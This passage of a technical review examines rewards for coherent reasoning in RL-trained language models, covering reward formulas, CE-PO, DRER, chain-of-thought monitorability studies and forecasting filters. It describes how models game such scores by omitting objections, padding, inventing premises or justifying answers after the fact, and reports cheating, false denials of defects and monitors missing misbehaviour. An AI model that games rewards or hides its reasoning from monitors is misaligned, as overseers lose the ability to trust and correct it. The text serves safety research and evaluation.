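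The gate and the sum differ by only three problems on a test set of 46. Another of their results suggests how much of this difference could be noise. They trained with two responses per question, and in a group of two, standard GRPO gives the better response the same advantage however small the gap in reward. The base reward for a right answer therefore shouldn't have mattered as long as right answers still beat wrong ones, but changing it from 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7 lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

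*What Broke &amp; Why* also recommends gating secondary rewards instead of adjusting their weights. It warns that if almost every answer is wrong, the gate blocks nearly all secondary rewards and the model can't start learning. Possible remedies are to train on worked examples first, start with easier questions or give partial credit. Partial credit also helps with normalization, because accuracy scores then vary among wrong answers and the accuracy weight has an effect again.

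A gate can also work the other way round, rewarding a right answer only if the reasoning passes a check. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested this gate and a weighted sum, with 0.8 on verified reasoning and 0.2 on the answer. Adding process checks raised accuracy on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4–5%. The gate requires a very reliable check. With the extraction errors assumed earlier, a trace that answers five objections would fail about 38% of the time and would then earn nothing, even if its answer were right.

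Developers can also keep the second score out of the reward. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, generate more responses than they need and use a step-scoring model to choose among them. They keep the right answers with the best reasoning scores, along with wrong answers chosen either at random or for having the worst scores. They then train the model on these responses, rewarding only correctness. In a sample of 2,000 responses, a judge found flawed reasoning behind 26.3% of the right answers, and discarding the lower-scoring half removed 65.9% of those flawed traces. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the scores helped only moderately. This method still favors traces that score well, but a high score can't give a trace a larger advantage than other right answers in the group.

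### CE-PO: measuring influence inside the model

*Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) uses a power mean to combine two scores, the second of which is very different from anything an argument graph provides. Its method, CE-PO, measures how much the prompt influences the reasoning, the reasoning influences the answer, and the prompt directly influences the answer inside the model.

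A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. To measure the influence of the reasoning on the answer, CE-PO calculates how tiny changes to the numbers for the reasoning would change the probability of the answer. The result is a matrix of sensitivities. Some of this sensitivity has nothing to do with meaning and comes from length or common words. CE-PO therefore shuffles the tokens of the reasoning several times, repeats the calculation, and removes the patterns that also appear with shuffled text. It turns the remaining matrix into a score between 0 and 1:

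$$S = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}$$

The $\sigma$ values are the matrix's singular values, which measure the sensitivity in different directions. $\sigma_1$ is the largest, so $S$ is the share of the sensitivity in the strongest direction.

The reward combines the three scores with $r$, a measure of how similar the answer is to a reference answer:

$$R = \big(0.7\,r^{p} + 0.1\,S_{\text{prompt→reasoning}}^{p} + 0.1\,S_{\text{reasoning→answer}}^{p} + 0.1\,S_{\text{prompt→answer}}^{p}\big)^{1/p}, \qquad p = 0.2$$

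What Wang and colleagues call "causal coherence" is closer to faithfulness. In the power-cable example, a model that relied on its argument about copper and one that copied the answer from the stray line could write the same paragraph. Their argument graphs would be identical, but their internal sensitivities could differ. But CE-PO can't detect a contradiction, and it can give a high score to a model that relies on a terrible argument.

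Even as a measure of faithfulness, the score is incomplete. The stray line is part of the prompt, and CE-PO rewards direct influence from the prompt to the answer, so copying it might not lower the score. The formula also measures how concentrated the influence is, not how strong, so $S$ would be the same if every sensitivity were a hundred times smaller. An answer that barely depends on the reasoning could therefore still score well.

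Wang and colleagues trained five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics, causal questions, law and logic. The better CE-PO version beat the best baseline by 2.2 to 8.2 points on average, depending on the model. The abstract reports a gain of up to 9.58 points, but this is relative to an untrained model. The judge counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was also valid, so some of the gain may come from better explanations. The baselines were also fairly weak, because their only reward was similarity to the reference answer.

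Tests with Llama-3-8B show how much the formula matters:

| Version of the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 43.6% |
| Similarity to the reference answer only | 43.8% |
| Influence scores only | 46.9% |
| Weighted sum ($p = 1$) | 46.2% |
| Power mean with $p = 10$ | 42.9% |
| Power mean with $p = -2$ | 48.0% |
| Power mean with $p = 0.2$ | 50.7% |
| Power mean with $p = 0.2$, right/wrong verdict instead of similarity | 43.0% |

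The power mean beat the sum by 4.4 points. However, this compares individual trained models, and Wang and colleagues chose $p = 0.2$ after extensive experiments. Replacing similarity with a yes-or-no verdict removed the whole gain (last row), which is discouraging for tasks with checkable answers. Wang and colleagues think mixing a binary score with continuous ones makes training unstable. The normalization problem may also contribute, because with a binary verdict, the reward differences within a group often come only from the influence scores.

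The tests for gaming mostly measured response length. One model's responses stayed well below the 2,048-token limit with the shuffling step but grew to reach it without that step. When Wang and colleagues removed any one of the three influence scores, accuracy fell to between 28% and 32%, far below that of the untrained model, and responses grew longer. The full reward kept response lengths close to those of the original model. These results suggest that the full reward resists padding but is fragile. The tests don't cover other kinds of gaming, such as making the answer depend on a single keyword in the reasoning.

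They also compared three influence scores with a judge's verdicts on 1,000 responses. All three were higher on average for correct responses, and the differences were very unlikely to be due to chance. But the differences were only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the scores are weak evidence of whether any single response is correct.

### DRER: does the reasoning help?

He, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, reward reasoning that makes the right answer more likely. Their method, Dynamic Reasoning Efficiency Reward (DRER), calculates the average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens twice, with the model's reasoning in view ($\ell_{\text{with}}$) and without it ($\ell_{\text{without}}$). The reward is

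$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \tanh(\ell_{\text{with}} - \ell_{\text{without}})$$

The second term is +0.82 if the reasoning raises the probability of a one-token answer from 25% to 80%, and −0.82 if it lowers the probability from 80% to 25%. When the response is correctly formatted, a right answer earns a task reward of 3 and a wrong one earns −0.5, so the second term can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

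DRER uses a weighted sum but avoids the worst problem with a coherence term. When every answer in a group is wrong, it favors the reasoning that makes the right answer most likely. The argument for Sydney would lose reward because it makes the right answer, "Canberra", less likely. DRER rewards useful reasoning whether or not it is coherent, so a messy trace can still earn a bonus if it makes the right answer more likely.

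DRER also shrinks the advantage of any response that is unusually short or long compared with recent correct ones. A response 20 tokens over the upper length limit keeps about 8% of its advantage. Negative advantages shrink too, so an overly long wrong answer receives little penalty.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with DRER improved from 13% to 60% accuracy on LogicTree, a set of generated deduction problems, and solved 31% of the deepest ones. Most of the gain may come from ordinary training on correct answers, but the same training without DRER reached lower accuracy. He and colleagues also report that responses used 75% fewer tokens than those of the baselines.

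Before training, they compared the two probabilities on 500 grade-school problems and 500 LogicTree problems. Where reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one, the log-probability rose by an average of 2.46 on the grade-school problems and 1.81 on the LogicTree problems. Where the model was right both with and without reasoning, it fell by an average of 0.47 and 4.76, respectively. The reward would therefore often penalize sound reasoning on questions that the model can already answer directly.

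### Changing the weight on process rewards

The most direct test of different weights in a sum is the July 2026 comparison by Palandye and colleagues, whose process reward counted steps that matched a reference solution. Accuracy for all five weightings was:

| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
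| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

Giving the process reward more weight generally helped, but a weight of 0.1 gave worse results than none. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflicted. Chance is just as plausible, since they trained each version only once. GRPO also makes the weights hard to interpret. When the answers in a group were all right or all wrong, the process reward had the same effect at a weight of 0.1 as at 0.9.

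These results don't justify putting most of the weight on coherence. The last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the answer, so this process reward already includes much of the information in the outcome reward, while a coherence score isn't tied to the correct answer in this way.

### Choosing a combination

If a program can check the answer, a gate is the safest of the three formulas. It gives no signal when every answer is wrong, but neither does an answer-only reward. The remaining risk comes from groups in which every answer is right. A developer can limit this risk by capping the coherence bonus, as Tu and colleagues do by giving reasoning scores of 4 and 5 the same reward. A developer can also skip these groups, as in DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains only on groups with both right and wrong answers. Coherence then affects training only in groups where correctness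 does too.

A weighted sum of correctness and a second score makes more sense when the second score also depends on the right answer, as in DRER. The main advantage of adding a coherence score this way is that the model can still learn when every answer is wrong, but it may learn to argue well for wrong answers.

The power mean suits tasks where answers receive graded scores, such as similarity to a reference or marks from a judge. The answers in a group then rarely all have the same accuracy score, and a low exponent stops high coherence from making up for a poor answer. With right-or-wrong scores, the power mean has little advantage over a gate.

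When no program can check the answer, a judge with a reference solution can decide which responses pass the gate. Tu and colleagues' judge agreed with human graders on 19 of 20 randomly chosen responses. If the judge is too lenient, wrong answers pass the gate and can earn reward for coherence. All the experiments with these combined rewards had reference answers, reference solutions or tests. For a question with none of these, such as whether to move a painting, the accuracy term would have to come from a judge's opinion. Without an accuracy term, GRPO would train the model on coherence alone, and giving coherence a smaller weight would not weaken its effect.

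## How traces come to look coherent, and tests that show it

A model rewarded for coherence can get the reward by reasoning better or by writing text that merely scores better. Training reinforces both equally, because the score depends only on the finished trace. With TRACE, a model soon learned to write empty but well-formed arguments. Scores based on argument graphs can also be gamed, and most ways of gaming them make the trace less useful to readers.

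### Four ways to raise the score

*Leaving out objections* takes the least effort. In the train example, the full trace gives the recommendation $a$ a DF-QuAD strength of 0.73. If the model never mentions the engineering works ($b$), nothing attacks $a$, and the live board raises it to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.80$. A better reply can't beat this. If the reply $c$ has strength $s$, then

$$\sigma(a) = 0.80 - 0.35\,(1 - s)$$

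If a trace raises the objection and then ignores it, $a$ scores 0.45. Answering the objection raises that score a lot, but even a perfect reply only brings $a$ back to 0.80, the score it would have if the trace had left the objection out. With the grounded extension, leaving the objection out and answering it well score the same in principle, though extraction errors still favor leaving it out. A designer could have another program list likely objections for each question and add them to every graph. A trace that ignores the works would then score 0.45. This covers only the objections that the program lists.

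*Padding with safe steps* raises the score when it counts claims or adds up support. If the score is the share of claims in the grounded extension, the train trace gets 3 out of 4, and adding six undisputed but irrelevant facts raises it to 9 out of 10. Discarding claims with no path to the answer stops this, but the model can still present trivial remarks as reasons. Ten reasons with a strength of 0.1 each have a combined support of $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$, more than the live board's 0.6. Novelty rules like SPRING's are one defense, but they require a solver to determine what is new.

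*Inventing premises* is just as easy, because a made-up claim keeps its starting score until something attacks it. If the model adds the claim that the driver has promised to make up time, and the scorer gives it 0.6, the strength of $a$ rises from 0.73 to 0.85.

The model can also *write the argument after settling on the answer*. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) points out that answer-only rewards already let a model guess and then justify the guess. A coherence reward improves the justification without making the model use it to reach the answer. Rewards for individual steps have a similar weakness. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learn to write "convincing but disconnected" steps, which a reward model rates as sound but which don't help produce the answer.

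Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found evidence of both invented premises and early answers. They gave questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, to five models with up to 9 billion parameters. A simple probe of each model's internal activations just before the reasoning began predicted the final answer. On three of the four tasks, the probe scored between 0.81 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the fourth, logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most, it scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

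Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the models wrote. The answers often flipped, and the reasoning sometimes changed to fit. In one case, the model supported its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. They sorted the resulting traces like this:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | sound reasoning | non-entailment |
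| Some premise false | confabulation | hallucination |

A coherence check can catch the traces in the right-hand column, but it accepts both kinds on the left. If a model has settled on a wrong answer, a coherence reward would favor confabulation over non-entailment. That would make the error harder to spot, because a reader can see that a conclusion doesn't follow without knowing any of the facts. Nobody has tested this prediction in training. The experiment used small models from 2024, and pushing the activations of a model trained for longer reasoning rarely flipped its answers.

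The text of a step is a poor guide to whether it affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had models continue 50 times from each point in a trace and measured how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two sentences both suggested that the model had made an error. A general doubt about the setup changed nothing, but a doubt about the coordinates of point A raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Judge models that read the trace could find some of the important steps, but they scored far below the limit set by noise in the measurements. A model trained specifically for the task came close to that limit on wrong answers but not on right ones. A step that changes nothing in this test may still matter, because the model might write an equivalent step whenever it continues from the point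 just before it.

### Local errors before and after training

Traces can become tidier even when the reward ignores them. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K's grade-school problems with GRPO, using a reward that checked only the final answer. They then had GPT-4o translate traces from before and after training into first-order logic and label four kinds of error:

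- *False premise*, such as reading "4 vacations per year" as four vacations in total.
- *False rule*, which covers wrong operations, invalid inferences and missing steps.
- *Calculator error*, such as $5 \times 6 = 10$.
- *Format error*, meaning that the answer isn't in the required box.

A trace without these errors counted as coherent. This measure is closer to the correctness of individual steps than to coherence as defined earlier, since a trace that misreads the question fails even if its claims fit together.

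On problems that the model solved both before and after training, coherence improved, reaching as much as 96%. On problems that it solved only after training, about 85% of the new traces were coherent, compared with 0% of the old ones. This second comparison is less fair because Samineni and colleagues counted a trace as coherent only if its answer was right, so none of the old traces could qualify.

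Some of the results come from 4 or 16 responses per question, and a question counted as coherent if at least one correct response had an error-free trace. This favors the trained model, because training could raise the share of coherent questions just by producing more correct answers. If half of all correct traces are error-free, a question with two correct responses would count as coherent 75% of the time, and one with eight more than 99% of the time. The results for single responses don't have this problem.

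The bigger weakness is the judge, GPT-4o, whose labels were only 57.8% accurate on a human-labelled set with 25 examples of each error and 100 error-free traces. If this is ordinary accuracy, a judge that never reported an error would have scored about 50%. The prompt also included an instruction not to report an error when in doubt, which probably made both sets of traces look more coherent than they were.

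Even a perfect result on this measure wouldn't show that the solutions are valid, because a trace can avoid every error on the judge's list, or every error the judge notices, and still fail to establish its conclusion. For example, a model might test a formula for 1, 2 and 3 and then present it as true for all numbers. If every calculation is right, an unreliable judge could easily overlook the unjustified last step. Samineni and colleagues also distinguish coherence from validity. In their abstract they go further and state that coherence improves "without necessarily producing valid or correct solutions", but they never measured the coherence of wrong answers.

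The study shows that a model trained with a coherence reward should be compared with one trained only on answers. If answer-only training already removes some local errors, a comparison with the original model will give the coherence reward too much credit.

### What a reader can lose

When a model stops mentioning the engineering works, its trace becomes more coherent and harder to monitor. Its recommendation may be the same, but the reader no longer sees the one warning worth checking.

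Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, found that rewards for causal importance can also backfire. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle, rewarding correctness plus one of several measures of whether the answer depends on the trace. Two of these measures, including the causal-importance measure from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, cut the trace short and check whether the answer becomes less likely or changes. CRoS, the new method, shuffles the steps instead and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes.

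| Reward added to correctness | Tokens per trace | Informative steps | Admits using a hint | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,890 | 52% | 18.8% | 41.8% |
| Cutting the trace short (early answering) | 350 | 41% | 4.8% | 34.2% |
| Cutting the trace short (causal importance) | 316 | 31% | 10.7% | 34.2% |
| Shuffling the steps (CRoS) | 1,762 | 54% | 34.0% | 46.8% |

The hint column gives the share of traces that acknowledged a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed answer. It includes only cases where the hint changed the model's answer.

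Rewarding a model when cutting its trace short changed its answer led to short traces with little information in them. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that an answer without much reasoning behind it is partly a guess, so almost any cut can change it. Another model was rewarded when inserting errors into its trace changed its answer. It corrected itself less often, in 12% of traces instead of 18%, because self-correction would have kept the inserted error from changing the answer.

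These results make the earlier success with a causal-importance reward less reassuring. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that accuracy held steady and reasoning steps became more concrete, but they used a different model and different tasks. Even CRoS made the trained model follow misleading hints more often and decline fewer unanswerable questions, possibly because the model relied more on whatever its trace contained.

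Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that training against a monitor of a model's traces can produce misbehavior that the monitor doesn't detect. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that this can happen even when the monitor sees only the outputs. Changing the style of traces can also make them less informative. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), training on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the voices of different personas made models less monitorable, and asking the models to be transparent recovered some of the lost monitorability. A coherence reward also changes how traces are written, so developers can't assume it is safe just because monitoring isn't part of the reward.

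A small amount of pressure on reasoning traces may be harmless. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let grading models see the traces during part of its training, which affected 1.5% of responses for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It concluded that the accident probably had little effect, since seeing the traces made no measurable difference to the grades and monitorability stayed fairly constant. In further experiments, OpenAI graded traces on purpose, usually for more responses than the accident had affected, and the properties it measured didn't change much.

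Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agrees. The reviewer estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the concern that the accident would otherwise raise. Some concern remains because different properties of traces may change at different speeds, so a model might stop making rare but important admissions without any visible change in its average monitorability.

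This reassurance doesn't apply to a coherence reward. The review assumes that the effect on traces grows with the number of responses affected and with how much of the variation in reward comes from the trace. Both were probably small in OpenAI's accident. A coherence reward applies to every response, and in a GRPO group where all the answers are right, it can account for all the variation in reward.

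Developers may also have less room for a loss of monitorability than they used to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes GPT-6 Astra's model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The decrease has no known connection to coherence rewards.

### Training traces to be informative

The best evidence that pressure on traces can help comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. Their reward doesn't depend on whether a trace looks good. It depends on how much the trace reveals about the output that follows. For each prompt, the model writes $n$ traces, each followed by its own output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model assigns to output $i$ after trace $k$, and let $L_i$ be the length of output $i$ in tokens. The reward for response $i$ is

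$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + \cdots + p_{in})/n}$$

The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own trace than after a typical trace for the same prompt. Its average estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Suppose a model writes four traces about getting to the meeting, and one of them leads to the answer "train". This one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others. The average across the four traces is 0.3, so the reward is $\log(0.9/0.3) \approx 1.10$. If "train" were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be 0, however well argued they were.

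Anwar and colleagues cap the highest rewards in each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative traces. They also limit how far the model can change the outputs that follow a given trace, because it could otherwise raise the reward by giving ordinary phrases a private meaning. Their method needs no correct answers, labels or monitor during training.

They tested it on models whose traces had become less informative, and on ordinary models answering potentially harmful requests. As a control, they trained other models with a reward for longer traces:

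| Setting | What a monitor of the trace achieved | Before | Informative traces rewarded | Long traces rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | cheating detected | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Customer support | false denials of defects detected | 39.5% | 93.1% | 38.8% |
| HarmBench | accuracy in predicting safe and unsafe replies | 63.8% | 74.6% | 58.6% |
| StrongREJECT | same | 68.1% | 73.4% | 64.7% |
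| SORRY-Bench | same | 64.5% | 69.8% | 61.4% |

The accuracy figures average the results for safe and unsafe replies, so a monitor can't score well by always choosing the more common kind. In the coding experiment, false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Cheating fell from 86.3% of answers to 26.6%, and correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Without the limit on how outputs could change, the monitor detected more of the cheating (54.5%) but raised false alarms on 20.1% of honest answers.

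These are substantial gains, but the abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is too strong. The coding monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, then tried to restore how complete and understandable a judge rated them. Training recovered 56.3% of the drop in ratings on one set of science questions, but only 42.4% on MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on the AIME. Rewarding length was also competitive here, so longer traces may explain much of this recovery.

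A model could earn this reward by copying its answer into the trace. When Anwar and colleagues removed the copies they detected, monitorability hardly changed. The traces also had more influence on the outputs after training on the coding and customer-support tasks. Their influence didn't increase on the safety benchmarks, but there were fewer traces in which the model planned to comply with a harmful request and then didn't comply.

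Rewarding a trace for being informative is quite different from rewarding it for being coherent. In the power-cable example, the trace "The prompt lists B as the answer, so I'll choose B" is a poor argument, but a reader can learn from it exactly what happened. A polished paragraph about copper is a better argument, though it leaves out the influence of the stray line. The reward for information doesn't favor polish or penalize bad reasoning, so the argument that puts an embassy in Sydney could earn a high reward because it makes the model's wrong answer predictable.

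A developer might therefore use this method after coherence training to restore information that the traces have lost. Nobody has tried this combination, and it might undo some of the coherence. Anwar and colleagues don't yet know how well their gains last through further training.

### A test protocol

To test whether a coherence reward has improved reasoning, a developer should compare four models: the original, one trained only on answers, one trained with the coherence reward and one trained with a placebo reward. The test questions should come with documents that contain known facts and at least one serious objection, such as a notice about engineering works. The tests should not become part of the reward, because the *CRoS* experiments suggest they would then stop measuring what they were designed to measure.

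| Test | Expected if reasoning improved | Expected if only the score improved |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an objection and its reply | score stays the same or falls | score rises, and new traces contain fewer objections |
| Insert a false premise | score falls | score stays the same |
| Shuffle the steps | original answer becomes less likely | answer's probability hardly changes |
| Use a second extractor | most of the gain remains | most of the gain disappears |
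| Compare with a placebo reward | coherence reward does better | both do equally well |
| Change the reasoning | answer changes with it | answer stays the same |

*Removing an objection* is worth doing before training because it tests the score itself. DF-QuAD fails this test because removing an objection raises the score for recommending the train from 0.73 to 0.80. After training, the developer should also count how many of the objections in the documents each model mentions and answers. Suppose the original model mentions 60 out of 100 and answers 40, while the trained model mentions 20 and answers 18. The share of mentioned objections that get an answer has risen from 67% to 90%, but the trained model answers fewer than half as many objections as the original.

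An example of *inserting a false premise* is changing the trace to state that the works ended yesterday when the documents give the end date as next week. A score based only on the argument graph will not change, however well the model reasons, so this test shows whether the scorer's fact-checking works. Counting false premises in unedited traces then shows whether training has led the model to invent more of them.

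For the *shuffle test*, Yu, Chen and colleagues treat each line as a step and use only traces with at least four steps. They put the steps in two random orders that differ clearly from the original, then calculate the answer's average log-probability with a frozen copy of the original model. Shuffling should lower this log-probability more after useful training, but a small drop isn't proof of gaming, since independent reasons can come in any order. The coherence score should barely change, because the claims and their logical relations are the same. If it changes a lot, the extractor is probably relying on position or on words like "so" and "but".

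A second extractor should come from a different model family and play no part in training. If the coherence score rises by 0.25 with the original extractor but by only 0.05 with the new one, four fifths of the gain may come from quirks of the original. Anwar and colleagues made a similar check with three judge models and measured almost identical improvements of 0.18 to 0.19 points. Removing known shortcuts before rescoring also helps. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues worried that a model might repeat the question in its trace to make the trace look self-contained, so they deleted these repetitions, and some improvement remained.

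The *placebo* can give each response another response's score, as suggested for TRACE. The experiment with shortened traces shows that a reward for length is a useful extra control. Each reward needs several training runs.

The developer can test whether *changing the reasoning changes the answer* by replacing "the live board shows no delay" with "the live board shows a 50-minute delay", adjusting the later steps to match, and letting the model answer. An obvious mistake is a less suitable edit, because a good model should notice and correct it. The developer should also remove the reasoning entirely, since the two interventions can give different results. When Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted a misleading argument on questions about anachronisms, every model changed more than half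 its answers. A model may therefore follow an edited trace even when it would have given the same answer without the original.

These tests don't directly measure how much training weakens oversight, so the developer should also test monitorability before and after training. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers multiply the share of misbehavior that a monitor detects by the share of good behavior that it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the code for this measure in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

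All of these comparisons depend on having enough questions to detect a change. A developer needs about 385 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of objections mentioned. Detecting a change in the frequency of something that appears in one trace out of a thousand would take many thousands of questions.

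## Using the score to filter or monitor without training on it

A developer can also score finished traces without training on the score, using it to filter answers or to monitor traces by selecting some for a person to read. The scorer makes the same mistakes as it would in training, but the model doesn't adapt to them. Suppose an extractor wrongly classifies a certain phrase as strong support, and the phrase appears in 2% of traces. A model trained on the score would learn to write the phrase more often, but without that training the rate will stay at about 2%. This approach also avoids the loss of monitorability that rewards on traces can cause.

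### Picking the best of many samples

Selecting traces by their score brings back some of the pressure that training on it would create. Suppose the developer samples several traces for each question and keeps the one with the highest coherence score, and a trace with the misread phrase always scores highest. The phrase appears in 2% of single traces, but the selected trace will contain it 28% of the time with 16 samples ($1 - 0.98^{16}$) and 73% of the time with 64.

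Random errors do less damage. If real coherence and the scorer's error are independent, follow bell curves, and vary equally from trace to trace, the highest-scoring trace will be more coherent than average, but only by half as much as its score suggests.

Rerunning a model until its trace passes is also a form of selection. If a check catches 80% of faulty traces, and the model gets five tries at a question it always reasons about incorrectly, a faulty trace will pass 67% of the time.

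Selecting traces by their score is still weaker than training on the score, because selection can only choose among traces the model already writes. This limit offers less protection if the developer later trains the model on the selected traces, or keeps adjusting the training until the monitor flags fewer traces.

### Forecasts that match their arguments

The most direct test of coherence as a filter comes from forecasting. Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022), in *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, had proposed blocking forecasts that are irrational in light of the forecaster's own arguments and votes. In 2025, Gorur and colleagues defined coherence with two thresholds, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$. Let $\sigma(f)$ be the DF-QuAD strength of a statement $f$ about the future, given the forecaster's arguments, and let $P(f)$ be the probability that the forecaster assigns to it. The forecast is coherent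 in three cases:

- $\sigma(f) < \xi_1$ and $P(f) < \xi_2$
- $\sigma(f) > \xi_1$ and $P(f) > \xi_2$
- $\sigma(f) = \xi_1$ and $P(f)$ is within a small margin of $\xi_2$

The first threshold is the point where the arguments for the statement begin to outweigh those against it. The second, $\xi_2$, is the probability one would expect before hearing any arguments. Suppose a tennis player has a 20% chance of winning a tournament, and a forecaster with mostly favorable arguments raises this to 30%. The forecast is coherent if $\xi_2$ is 0.2, but not if it is 0.5.

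Gorur and colleagues took 595 questions from the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open and turned their possible answers into 2,923 statements. Four language models gave a probability for each statement. They also wrote arguments for and against it and scored each argument. The statement itself started at 0.5, and both thresholds were 0.5. The filter then removed every incoherent forecast:

| Model | Accuracy on all 2,923 | One argument per side: forecasts kept | Accuracy | Several per side: forecasts kept | Accuracy |
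|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 1,716 | 80% | 1,922 | 73% |
| Llama 3 | 75% | 1,294 | 82% | 2,064 | 79% |
| Mistral | 77% | 1,621 | 80% | 2,280 | 81% |
| Mixtral | 75% | 1,693 | 78% | 1,668 | 75% |

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose the most, from 69% to 80%, with one argument on each side. More arguments usually reduced the gain, and Mixtral's accuracy stayed at 75%.

### Easier questions and simpler filters

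The filter doesn't improve any individual forecast. A developer who needs an answer for every statement, and uses the original forecast when the filter rejects it, gets the same 69% accuracy from GPT-4o-mini as without the filter. The useful result is that coherent forecasts were more reliable than incoherent ones. Based on the published figures, GPT-4o-mini's rejected forecasts were right about 53% of the time. For the other three models, with one argument per side, around 70% of the rejected forecasts were right.

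The statements that passed the filter may also have been easier. When a question has five possible answers, most of the resulting statements are false. If exactly one answer per question came true, only 595 of the 2,923 statements were true, and a forecaster who always said "no" would score about 80%. GPT-4o-mini reached that accuracy only after filtering. A filter that happened to remove mostly "yes" forecasts would raise accuracy without detecting any bad reasoning. Gorur and colleagues don't report how many "yes" and "no" forecasts remained or how hard the remaining questions were.

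They also didn't compare coherence with confidence. A fair comparison would keep the 1,716 forecasts furthest from 50% and check whether those also reach 80%. Those forecasts might, because the coherence check is simple when there is one argument per side. The statement's strength is above 0.5 exactly when the model scores its supporting argument higher than its attacking one. The filter therefore tests whether two judgments by the same model agree, and they probably disagree more often when the model is unsure. Another simple control would be to ask for the forecast twice and keep only the answers that agree.

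In a later experiment, *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) used the graph to make the forecast, judging each of the same 2,923 statements by whether its strength reached 0.5. With one argument per side, this gave 74% for GPT-4o-mini and 78% for Llama 3, better than their direct forecasts in the earlier experiment. Mixtral got 67% and Mistral 65%, much worse than their direct forecasts. Adding a second layer of arguments lowered all four, to between 56% and 69%. Classifying news abstracts as arguments for or against a statement gave at most 49%, perhaps because abstracts rarely contain an argument. Using news articles to help a model write its own arguments worked better, especially on a second set of questions, where it raised Gemma 2 from 68% to 81%.

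Forecasts can also be incoherent with one another, for example if they give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried several ways of repairing such conflicts in forecasts from GPT-5.1. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (lower is better). Adjusting the probabilities until no conflicts remained lowered the score by only 2.8%. Having a language model reconcile them, without training it for the task, also removed every conflict but raised the score by 4.0%. Averaging ten forecasts for each question lowered it by 6.6%.

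The best method lowered it by 9.3%, using a second model trained to reconcile related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. Without that reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so the reasoning contained useful information that consistency alone didn't provide. The developer could use this information without training the forecaster.

### What people count as coherent

Gorur and colleagues also tested their filter on visitors to a London festival, who debated three future events. One was whether Labour would win a majority in the 2024 British election. The visitors' average forecast was 60.7%, while a betting market implied 95%. Keeping only coherent forecasts, with the market's 95% as $\xi_2$, raised the average to 63.3% but left six of 54 people. The filter moved the average towards the outside forecast on all three questions. This is weak evidence, because the outside forecast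 was both the threshold and the standard of comparison.

In an online study, participants saw a fictional forecaster's votes on some arguments, together with a forecast, and said whether they agreed with the forecast. The 46 participants who passed the attention checks judged 184 cases. Their judgments matched the definition of coherence in 96 cases, about as many as expected by chance. They accepted 76 of the 128 forecasts that were incoherent under the definition.

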